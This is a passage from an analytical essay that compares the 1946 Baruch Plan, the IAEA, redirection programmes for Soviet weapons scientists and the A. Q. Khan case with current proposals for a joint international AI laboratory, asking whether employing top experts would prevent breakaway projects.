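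Baruch's main addition was a set of penalties, fixed in advance, for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants or interfering with its work. He also insisted that no Security Council veto should protect a violator. He reasoned that there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls and penalties were working.

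*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of these negotiations written with AI and other new technologies in mind, points to two less prominent changes. Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private industry, and he made a survey of Soviet resources an early step. The Americans could therefore have learned what resources the Soviet Union had and then abandoned the process, having given up very little.

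### The Soviet reply and the Soviet bomb

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a rival plan five days later that reversed the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any at the time. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, the veto would stay, and a committee under the Security Council would oversee compliance. The plan was close to the kind of agreement the consultants had rejected in March, because it left the dangerous plants under national control.

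The Soviet Union was already trying to build a bomb. Stalin had made the project a priority after Hiroshima, and spies had sent him information from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. His scientists also learned from an official American history of the bomb project, which the Soviet secret police had translated and printed in 30,000 copies. The Soviet project was not a breakaway programme, because there was no agreement to break. But an authority with the right to survey uranium deposits would have discovered the project early, so Stalin would have had to give it up or refuse the survey.

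The commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and everyone understood that the plan would therefore fail. The talks dragged on until November 1949, according to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress (Wu, 1972). The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Why did the plan fail?

Much of the argument was about the veto, but it was probably the least important issue. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out at the time that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war. No vote in the Security Council could stop them. Baruch had presented the veto to the public as so important that he could hardly compromise on it later.

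The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States gave up anything comparable. He made this problem worse, but it was already in the consultants' plan, which also wanted the authority to start by taking control of raw materials and left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

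Better sequencing might not have been enough. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to bomb, and some American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had atomic weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied the Americans without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival. The consultants' plan partly addressed this problem, because an authority that ran the plants itself would need fewer inspectors. But foreign geologists and engineers would still have worked all over the Soviet Union, and Stalin opposed foreign missions of any kind.

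American support was also weak. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up in about four years, but Groves controlled the secret information and his view prevailed. Officials who expected a monopoly lasting decades had little reason to trade it away. Even they didn't know how few bombs the United States had. One war plan from January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year.

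Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They think that clearer policymaking would not have saved the plan and that success would have required something like a different Soviet leadership or two countries of roughly equal strength. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The University of Maryland's collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, fits this view. Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement was possible or desirable.

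In a 1948 article quoted by Summerscales (2026) in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, Oppenheimer called Soviet non-cooperation an essential part of why the plan failed, but he also asked what the United States had done wrong. He thought it should have approached Soviet leaders directly instead of relying on a United Nations commission. Wu similarly faults American officials for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. These criticisms are fair, but Stalin's commitment to the bomb makes it doubtful that a better offer would have succeeded. However, most of the evidence about Stalin is indirect, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

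Technical mistakes would have caused trouble even if every country had signed. The consultants relied on "denaturing", mixing bomb material with another form of the same element so that it works in a reactor but not in a weapon. They expected about half of all atomic power to come from national reactors using this fuel. Denaturing uranium amounts to keeping its enrichment low, which a country with centrifuges can undo, and denaturing plutonium never became reliable. Other scientists criticised the idea within weeks, and Baruch warned that the public had overestimated it. Without denaturing, the authority would have had to take over far more of the industry or go back to inspecting national plants.

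Zaidi and Dafoe also draw more hopeful lessons. A plan that would have sounded absurd in 1940 became official American policy six years later, because the bomb was frightening and a terrible war had made people willing to try new institutions. Hard-headed officials supported it alongside idealists, though many of the officials dropped it as soon as relations with Moscow worsened. Scientists were indispensable while the consultants were writing the plan, but had little influence once Baruch took over. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that these lessons come from a single case. They also note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, whereas they see no such plateau for AI. If even a small lead in AI stays valuable, dividing capacity evenly among rivals may reassure them less.

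### What survived in the International Atomic Energy Agency

President Eisenhower revived part of the idea in December 1953, when he proposed an international agency to share nuclear materials and knowledge for peaceful use. That agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957. By then geologists had found that uranium was much more common than the consultants had thought, which made owning all the world's mines unrealistic.

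| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uranium mines** | Authority owns or leases them | Authority controls them, with more private operation | National | National |
| **Plants that can make bomb material** | Authority runs them | Authority runs them | National | National, with inspection in most countries |
| **Research on atomic explosives** | Authority only | Authority only | No international role | No role for the agency |
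| **Response to violations** | Other countries act on the warning | Fixed penalties, no veto | National law, veto stays | Report to the Security Council, veto stays |

The IAEA kept the 1946 plan's principle of controlling nuclear material rather than ideas, and it still promotes nuclear energy as well as inspecting it. It dropped the plan's international monopoly, so members may lawfully enrich uranium under inspection, and enrichment by a country is no longer a warning sign in itself. It also lacks the plan's balance of internationally owned plants across countries, which was meant to discourage any country from seizing the plants on its territory.

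The consultants thought the chances of a safe future were "hopeless" if nations carried out the dangerous activities themselves. That was too gloomy, given the Non-Proliferation Treaty's record. But they foresaw Iran's position fairly well. The country has lawful nuclear plants, its neighbours doubt its intentions, and inspectors can't settle the dispute.

Eisenhower's programme also spread expertise. Summerscales counts India and Pakistan among the countries that received peaceful nuclear help and later built weapons. The 1946 plan would have trained people in many countries too, but the authority would have kept control of the uranium they needed.

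The consultants wanted their proposed authority to lead the world in nuclear research. The IAEA does not do so, and it gets some of its expertise from a member state. All its inspectors train at Los Alamos on measuring instruments, many of which American scientists developed there. This arrangement has kept the inspectors technically competent, but it depends on the goodwill of a country with nuclear weapons.

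## Does employing the experts keep them out of secret programmes?

A peaceful job probably makes some weapons scientists less willing to help a secret programme, but nobody has shown that such jobs ever stopped one. The 1946 plan aimed only to staff an international authority well. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments went further and set up redirection programmes, which pay weapons scientists to do peaceful work so that states seeking the bomb would find it harder to hire them. These programmes help only if a secret project would struggle without those scientists and the job keeps them away from it.

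Governments have often acted as though a few experts could decide whether a weapons programme succeeds. Rehman (2025), in *The Battle for Brilliant Minds*, recalls that after the Second World War the United States brought over more than 1,600 of Nazi Germany's leading technical experts, and Soviet troops sent about 3,000 German specialists east by train. Rehman draws the same lesson for AI researchers. In November 2020 assassins, almost certainly working for Israel, killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's warhead research. Five months later Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent for the first time. Fakhrizadeh did not run the enrichment plants, but the episode suggests that a mature programme can outlast its most famous scientist.

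### What can't bomb designers write down?

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and by working with others, rather than from documents. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that bomb design depends heavily on it. The paper says that if the designers retired without training successors, the bomb would in a limited sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted one would have to work much of it out again.

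Many physicists on the American wartime project expected the bomb to be easy to design. Eugene Wigner even advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos for that reason. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945, but Soviet scientists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although some of its scientists had worked on the original. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that producing plutonium in a country ruined by war also took a massive effort, so missing skills were not the only reason the Soviet copy took four years.

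A failure inside the United States is better evidence. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, whose designers could read everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests fizzled, and one did not knock over the tower that held the device. Dennis blames the designers' inexperience in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, though they had also chosen unusually novel designs. Dennis reports that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that the country had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War.

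Those 50 designed some of the most sophisticated weapons in the world. A state that breaks a treaty might settle for something crude, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts could put together a crude device fairly quickly. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how Livermore tested a similar possibility in the 1960s by asking three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They came up with a credible design, but they did not have to make the material or build anything.

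Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but is unlikely to stop it. This seems the fairest reading of the evidence. A delay of a few years is still valuable if other governments use the time to find the programme and respond.

### Why might a centrifuge programme need so few people?

The nuclear engineer Scott Kemp thinks expertise is no longer much of an obstacle to enriching uranium. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, drew on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and once-secret American and British government studies, and concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human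 resources". Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, reproduces Kemp's estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Such a plant might have cost as little as 20 million dollars in 2014.

Kemp's conclusion is compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's because he studied how states get fissile material, while they studied how states turn it into a weapon. Getting the material is usually the hardest step, so Kemp's finding matters more for anyone who hopes to prevent a bomb by hiring the experts.

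Skills also become less scarce with time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. In its early years, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it. Modern manufacturing tools have probably made building centrifuges less dependent on rare skills too.

Experience still helps. Iran had the materials and plenty of information when it began making centrifuges, but many of the machines broke apart. Iranian engineers eventually traced this to a simple mistake technicians were making during assembly. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, thinks Iran lost a number of machines and probably some weeks, which an experienced colleague could have prevented. Kemp's evidence also includes countries with strong industries, such as Sweden and Italy, while Pakistan and Iran both started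 from stolen designs, so his claim about nearly all states is partly an extrapolation.

If he is even roughly right, nobody could prevent an enrichment programme just by hiring experts. In the earlier example, an employer had to hire more than 800 of a country's 1,000 skilled people to stop a bomb project that needed 200. If the project needs only 40, the employer has to hire more than 960.

### How does secrecy waste expertise?

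Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that biological weapons require more expertise than their ingredients suggest. The microbes exist in nature and much of the equipment is ordinary, but a programme also needs people who can share what they have learned, and managers who let them. Weaknesses in these areas held back South Africa's small programme and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, as well as larger efforts. Secrecy makes matters worse because it stops colleagues from comparing notes.

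Ben Ouagrham-Gormley later expanded the argument into a book, for which she interviewed people who had worked on the Soviet and American programmes. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) summarises the book's comparison of the two. In the Soviet programme, rigid planning, political interference and secrecy led staff to concentrate on following procedure, and sometimes to fake results. The American programme had no unified management, and officials repeatedly reorganised it.

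*Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former weapons plant in Kazakhstan, similarly concludes that money, recipes and equipment are not enough to make a militarily useful biological weapon. It also takes skills that the plant's workers built up through experience. That is an argument for redirection programmes, because a state that could hire those workers would avoid a lot of trial and error.

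But the Soviet programme became enormous despite its waste, so these obstacles do not protect anyone from a rich and patient state. They may also be shrinking. In January 2024, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley still thought that AI and other new tools did not remove the barrier, because they create problems that take new expertise to solve (George Mason University, 2024). AI has improved so much since then that this judgement needs rechecking.

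### Can bad management defeat a programme?

The political scientist Jacques Hymans argued in a 2012 book, *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, that states often fail to build the bomb because their leaders manage scientists badly. By his count, all seven countries that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that have launched one since, only three had succeeded by 2012, after about 17 years on average.

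This slowdown is odd, since the technology has become easier. Hymans attributes it to the kind of state that was trying to build the weapons. Scientists work best with some professional independence, but in many of the later cases, a ruler who depended on personal loyalty set impossible deadlines, promoted favourites and punished bad news. Saddam Hussein's government detained Jafar Dhia Jafar, one of Iraq's best physicists, for well over a year, and then put him in charge of secret enrichment. Braut-Hegghammer's research on Iraq and Libya, which Eden and colleagues also discuss, found that frightened scientists and officials gave their rulers unrealistic reports of progress.

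Kemp partly agrees. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the remaining hard part is knowing how to run a research programme, and names Libya and possibly Iraq as states held back by their own institutions.

Hymans's numbers have other possible explanations. Export controls became much tighter after the 1970s, and most of the later projects were run by states that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so had to hide them. Israel also bombed two of the countries involved. North Korea counts against the theory, because it is among the most personal dictatorships in the world and it got the bomb. Still, Libya had money and machines it could not use, and poor management is a convincing part of the explanation.

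If Hymans is right, the number of experts in a programme is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, and hiring away a few people who can organise a large project might slow the programme more than hiring away hundreds of ordinary specialists.

### How did the science centre in Moscow work?

Russian state funding for science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994. Thousands of people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons were left with little or no pay, and Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq, Libya or North Korea would hire them.

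The main international response was the International Science and Technology Center, or ISTC, which governments agreed to set up in Moscow in 1992. A smaller sister centre opened in Ukraine. Teams of scientists proposed peaceful projects, such as work on vaccines, radioactive waste and nuclear safeguards, and the United States, the European Union, Japan and other members chose which to fund. The centre could pay participants tax-free, directly into their personal bank accounts, so that less of the money was lost on the way. Most stayed at their old institutes and did the new work there.

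WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* reports that in seventeen years the ISTC funded more than 2,700 projects, gave out over $850 million and supported about 76,000 scientists. That is roughly $315,000 per project and $11,000 per scientist. Iraq's failed nuclear programme cost several times as much as the whole ISTC programme.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, assessed the ISTC when it had reached about 12,000 people. They called it successful, modest in cost and fairly uncontroversial, but warned that "one or two 'Klaus Fuchs's'" could still do damage. The centre could make selling secrets less tempting but could not prevent determined espionage.

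In August 2010 President Dmitri Medvedev announced that Russia would leave the ISTC. Russian officials had long complained about the centre's tax-free status and worried that foreigners were using it to spy. They also thought it had done its job, since most Soviet-era weapons scientists had retired or died and the government was funding science again. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, which now coordinated Russia's part in the ISTC, was competing with companies from the donor countries. Russian scientists supported the centre, but by then they had little political influence. Russia left in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

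An international body can employ experts only while the state where they live consents. Russia accepted foreign salaries for its weapons scientists when it was poor and stopped once it could pay them itself.

### Did the grants change anyone's mind?

The best attempt to test whether the Western grants reduced the danger is a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, reported in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005). About a fifth of the scientists said they would consider working in a state such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq.

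Deborah Ball described the survey's design in a lecture summarised in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. The scientists worked at twenty institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied unsuccessfully, and 38 per cent had never applied. Of those with grants, 12 per cent would consider moving to one of the four states, compared with 25 per cent of those without. Older scientists, women and people living near Moscow were less willing to go. Experience of weapons research made no difference.

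Ball and Gerber concluded that Western assistance programmes "work". In a conference paper, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, they added that Russian grants did not have the same effect, which suggests that money alone does not explain why the Western programmes worked. Contact with foreign colleagues or the hope of more Western work later may have mattered.

The difference between 12 and 25 per cent is probably not a fluke. With about 301 people in each group, and treating them as simple random samples, the standard error of the difference is

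√(0.12 × 0.88 / 301 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 301) ≈ 0.031

The usual margin of error is about twice that, or 6 percentage points, so the true difference would lie between 7 and 19 points. The real uncertainty is larger, because colleagues at the same institute tend to think alike.

The grants may not have caused the difference, because scientists chose whether to apply and funders chose among them. Those who won grants may already have had friends in the West, better English or better prospects at home, all of which would make North Korea less attractive. A comparison with unsuccessful applicants would be fairer, because they also wanted Western money, but there were only about 72 of them. If 25 per cent of that group were willing to go, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. The survey could also understate the good the grants did, if funders deliberately picked the people most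 likely to leave.

The answers were also about a hypothetical move, and people who said they would consider a job in Iran may never have taken one. Some may have hidden their real views from an interviewer. The US State Department's ISTC programme paid for the survey, so grant holders had a reason to sound loyal. The Ministry of Atomic Energy refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed many of the people who knew most about nuclear weapons.

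Even if the grants caused the whole difference, many people would still be willing to go. Suppose several scientists share a skill that a secret programme needs, and each decides independently. The table gives the chance that at least one of them would consider the job.

| People with the skill | No Western grants (25% willing) | All have Western grants (12% willing) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 32% |
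| 10 | 94% | 72% |
| 50 | almost 100% | over 99% |

Grants therefore help most when very few people have the skill a secret programme needs. They make almost no difference when dozens have it, unless the recruiter needs many of those people at once. A grant programme with limited money would do best to identify the rarest of these skills and support the people who have them.

### What did the auditors find?

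The US Energy Department ran its own redirection programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, from 1994. It supplemented scientists' salaries and tried to create permanent jobs for them by pairing their institutes with American companies. The department said it had supported more than 16,770 people and helped to create 2,790 private-sector jobs.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, cast doubt on both figures in its audit *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007). The auditors examined payment records for 97 projects with 6,453 participants. Of these participants, 3,472, or 54 per cent, claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. This group received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out. Whatever experience they claimed, 972 participants were born in 1970 or later, so they were unlikely to have worked on Soviet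 weapons.

The auditors interviewed officials at 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes, and officials at 10 of them said the money helped them recruit and keep young scientists. The programme may therefore have helped some former weapons institutes train a new generation.

The auditors could not confirm many of the jobs either. The department relied on figures that companies and institutes reported in good faith. One institute had supposedly created 350 jobs, but its officials knew of no more than 160, mostly part-time. An American company claimed 250 jobs from two projects, but at one of the institutes involved, production had not started and no scientist had moved into a commercial job. Of the 2,790 jobs, 898 were part-time, so some of the people who held them may still have been working at their old institutes.

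The Energy Department replied that its financial records for all projects showed that most participants did have weapons experience and had received most of the money. It argued that projects sometimes needed younger scientists to succeed and so attract older ones, and that a part-time civilian job still tied a scientist to peaceful work. It also complained that the auditors had generalised from projects they had not chosen at random. GAO answered that it had used many other sources, and doubted that the department could have analysed all its payment records in the time it took to reply.

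The two sides' figures are closer than they seem, and both claims could easily be true. In the 97 projects that GAO examined, 2,981 people, or 46 per cent of participants, claimed weapons experience. For a majority of all 16,770 participants to have had it, about 52 per cent of those in the other projects would need to have had it. But even on the department's account, a large minority of the people it paid may have had no weapons experience.

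Nobody could properly check participants' declarations of weapons experience. Participants had a reason to claim it, because the department's rules required at least 60 per cent of each team to have it. They also had reasons to keep quiet about it, since the Russian government disliked such questions and, according to three American laboratory officials, Russian law forbade them. In one case, an American official was sure that an institute had worked on biological weapons, but when the auditors visited, the project leader said it never had, and the department cancelled the project.

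According to GAO's follow-up to *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the department reviewed every payment since 1994, cancelled two projects at an institute of possible concern and decided to phase out more than 50 at lower-priority institutes. The department's intelligence staff also began checking the lists of participants.

Better records would not have shown whether the programme worked. They could show how many scientists it paid, but not how many it kept out of secret weapons work, since most of them might never have done such work anyway.

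### Did scientists leave for other weapons programmes?

The mass exodus that Western governments feared never happened. Many former Soviet scientists emigrated, but mostly to Western countries. Redirection programmes may be part of the reason. Another reason, according to Carrigan, is that states building the bomb seldom look for foreign experts. Successful programmes almost always rely on their own citizens, often after sending some of them abroad to learn.

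South Africa is her main example. In the 1950s and 1960s it sent scientists to American and European laboratories, partly under Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Most of the training was in peaceful technology, but the scientists later applied it to an enrichment and weapons programme at home. Iran followed much the same pattern. Russia had trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites by 2003, while American officials were concentrating on Russians who might leave.

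Her rule fits the later programmes better than the early ones. European refugees were essential to the American wartime project, and the Soviet Union put captured Germans and Austrians to work on enrichment. One of them, Gernot Zippe, helped develop a centrifuge there before his release in 1956. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) describe in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* how American intelligence then found him and persuaded him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia. That work led to a new generation of centrifuges in the United States and western Europe.

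At least one former Soviet weapons scientist appears to have helped a state of concern. Dennis, drawing on a 2011 IAEA report and press commentary, describes how Vyacheslav Danilenko went to Iran and apparently taught engineers there about technology used in detonators. Danilenko has denied working on nuclear weapons and says he specialised in making synthetic diamonds. The redirection programmes were meant to prevent such cases, but they missed him. If the reports are right, one person with a rare skill helped Iran more than many ordinary physicists would have.

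### How did A. Q. Khan steal from his employer?

Abdul Qadeer Khan already had a good job in a peaceful international project when he began to help Pakistan. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in March 1970 to develop centrifuges together, and their companies founded Urenco, a joint enrichment firm, the next year. In 1972 Khan, who had studied in West Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium, joined a Dutch engineering company that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner.

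Khan had only limited security clearance, but his employer asked him to help translate secret German centrifuge designs. After India's nuclear test in 1974, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. A Dutch colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious and warned the company, which did little. Khan left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of which firms supplied the parts. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not served the summons properly.

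Khan's network later spread the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Wood and colleagues trace its path back to the Netherlands. Much of the technology in those three covert programmes therefore came from a lawful civilian project that three friendly governments had set up to make reactor fuel.

Pakistan still had to learn how to use what Khan brought. It began work on enrichment in the mid-1970s and could build a bomb roughly a decade later. Dennis notes that China reportedly gave it a weapon design and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, but thinks even this did little to speed up Pakistan's own work. Libya got much less out of Khan's help, although the help it bought was more complete.

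Khan's case is a serious problem for the idea that employing experts keeps them loyal. His pay and working conditions did not outweigh his anger over Pakistan's defeat by India in 1971 and his wish to help Pakistan catch up. His job also gave him access to designs he could never have seen at home. A shared project could reduce this danger by checking its suppliers' staff and taking colleagues' warnings seriously, but it cannot teach people to do advanced work without giving them knowledge they could take elsewhere.

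### Does civilian nuclear help lead to weapons?

A state can misuse peaceful help without stealing anything, as India did. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 test, which it called a peaceful nuclear explosion.

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether this was part of a wider pattern. In his 2009 article "Spreading Temptation", he analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received more civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire the bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help trains people and provides equipment, which makes a weapons programme cheaper and leaders more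 confident that it will succeed. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reported a similar link in 2014 for technical aid through the IAEA.

Critics doubt that civilian nuclear help causes countries to seek weapons. A government already considering the bomb has a good reason to ask for reactors and training, so the interest in weapons may come before the help. Agreements are also a rough measure of help, because some led to large projects and others to almost nothing. Christoph Bluth objected in a 2010 exchange that the great majority of countries that received help never tried to build a bomb. Matthew Kroenig argued that the danger comes mainly from "sensitive" assistance, such as weapon designs or plants for making bomb material, and much less from ordinary reactors and training.

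Bluth's objection and Fuhrmann's finding can both be right. Suppose, to invent an example, that 4 in every 100 countries without civilian help start a weapons programme, and 8 in every 100 with help do. The help has doubled the risk, yet 92 of every 100 countries that received it started no weapons programme. The actual numbers are so small that a few cases can change the result. By Bleek's count, only 17 countries have ever launched a weapons programme, and statisticians have to explain those cases with many overlapping factors, such as wealth, rivalries and alliances.

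Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He accepts that such programmes make a bomb technically easier to build. But they also draw the attention of foreign intelligence agencies, and they give the country more to lose from sanctions because it depends on imported fuel and parts. These effects may roughly offset the technical advantage.

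The kind of help a country receives matters a good deal. Running a power station on imported fuel teaches people much less about making a bomb than working in an enrichment laboratory does, and it leaves the country dependent on its supplier. Carrigan proposes that governments tell the IAEA which foreign scientists are training in their laboratories and what they are working on. Such reports would not have stopped Khan, whose employer knew where he was and gave him the documents anyway, but they might have drawn attention earlier to the hundreds of Iranians training in Russia.

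## Would a joint AI laboratory prevent breakaway projects?

A joint AI laboratory could make breaking away less rewarding for its members, but it probably could not prevent a breakaway project just by employing the best researchers. Many capable people would remain outside it, and AI systems are taking over more of the research. Members would also gain models and skills that could help them break away later, much as Khan's job in the Netherlands helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme.

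No government has publicly agreed to an exclusive laboratory, so the argument is about written proposals.

### The main proposals

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed the strictest version of a joint laboratory. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other training runs above a fixed size. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the number used to train GPT-4. Cloud computing companies would enforce the limit, and members would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that did not join.

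MAGIC would attract leading researchers by offering money, prestige and computers they could not use anywhere else. The researchers would first try to match existing models with designs they could prove safe, and would stop if they failed. Members would share the benefits, such as new medicines. Hausenloy and colleagues did not address whether governments would accept any of this. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) now urges governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for another warning.

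Goldstein and Salib would keep AI development outside the joint laboratory legal. They suggest that the United States and China merge two of their most successful AI companies, for instance OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a laboratory they nickname OpenSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into it, and it would offer the best researchers in both countries the highest pay and the most computing power. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would split the chips for running models roughly equally, because a country with a ten-thousandth of the other's chips could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies of its model.

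The most detailed recent plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which the research group Forethought published in January 2026 as unfinished work. Its model is Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies created in 1964 to own a worldwide network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later.

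The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes in this project and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The project would hire companies such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies could otherwise afford. Members could train a model outside the project with more than 10²⁷ operations only if the project approved and could check that the model could not automate much AI research.

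"CERN for AI" is a looser label. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which mostly European governments share because its machines cost too much for any one of them. CERN does not stop anyone from doing physics elsewhere. In early 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published a blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, that calls for 30 to 35 billion euros over three years. The first members would be European Union countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The idea remains an aspiration, and Kettmaier (2026) was still arguing for it in June in *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca*.

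Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, describes a more ambitious version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. A coalition of companies and countries would first build very secure data centres, then work on safety, and only then pool its resources to build the most capable models. It would rely more on a large lead over everyone else than on a legal monopoly. Members could join gradually. One company might contribute 1 per cent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 per cent.

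### Why is a promise to share models not enough?

Goldstein and Salib point out that neither country could win an AI race if both always gave each other copies of their best models. But neither could trust the other to share its best. A government could secretly keep a better model than the one it handed over, and its rival could not tell from the model it received whether a better one existed.

A joint laboratory makes this kind of cheating harder. As long as it leads the world, both countries know that its models are the best available. A country that wants an advantage has to build a better model with whatever people and chips it has kept back, which is much more difficult than withholding a file.

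The argument is good, but it depends on the laboratory staying ahead. It also overlooks that a member could cheat by taking its own copy of the latest joint model and improving it in secret, instead of starting from nothing. The two countries would therefore still have to check each other's chips.

### What do CERN and Intelsat show?

Intelsat is the closer precedent for an exclusive project, because its founding agreements did not allow regional rivals. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes but needed some allied support for important decisions. Governments took only two years to negotiate the first agreements. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969.

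The monopoly did not last. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and set up a procedure for approving separate systems. Intelsat competed with domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and in 2001 its members privatised it. The Soviet Union had launched a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small.

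A second satellite network harmed nobody, whereas an exclusive AI laboratory is supposed to prevent a second frontier project. Armed forces also set up their own classified satellite systems while Intelsat ran the civilian one, so a shared commercial project did not remove the demand for national military ones. Forethought accepts that AGI would matter far more to armed forces than satellites did, which makes sharing harder, but thinks American dependence on foreign chip suppliers would give allies more bargaining power this time.

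| Institution or plan | Who belongs | Ban on outside work | What happens to talent | What deters leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atomic authority (1946 plan)** | United Nations members | Yes, for dangerous work | Authority recruits from many countries | Other countries take over the plants on their soil |
| **CERN** | Mostly European states | No | Visiting scientists mostly keep their jobs at home | Loss of access to shared machines |
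| **Intelsat** | United States and allies, later most countries | On regional rivals at first | Companies do the technical work under contract | Loss of service, returns and a vote |
| **Redirection programmes** | Donor and former Soviet states | No new ban | Scientists stay at their old institutes | Loss of grants |
| **MAGIC** | Open to all states | Yes, above a size limit | Laboratory hires the best and restricts later jobs | Chip export controls, loss of benefits |
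| **Goldstein and Salib** | United States and China | No | Two leading companies merge | Loss of the best models |
| **Forethought** | United States and eight allies, then others | Yes, above a size limit | Chosen companies do the work | Exclusion from AI trade, kill switches |
| **European "CERN for AI"** | European Union and partners | No | In-house teams and outside groups | Loss of access and funding |

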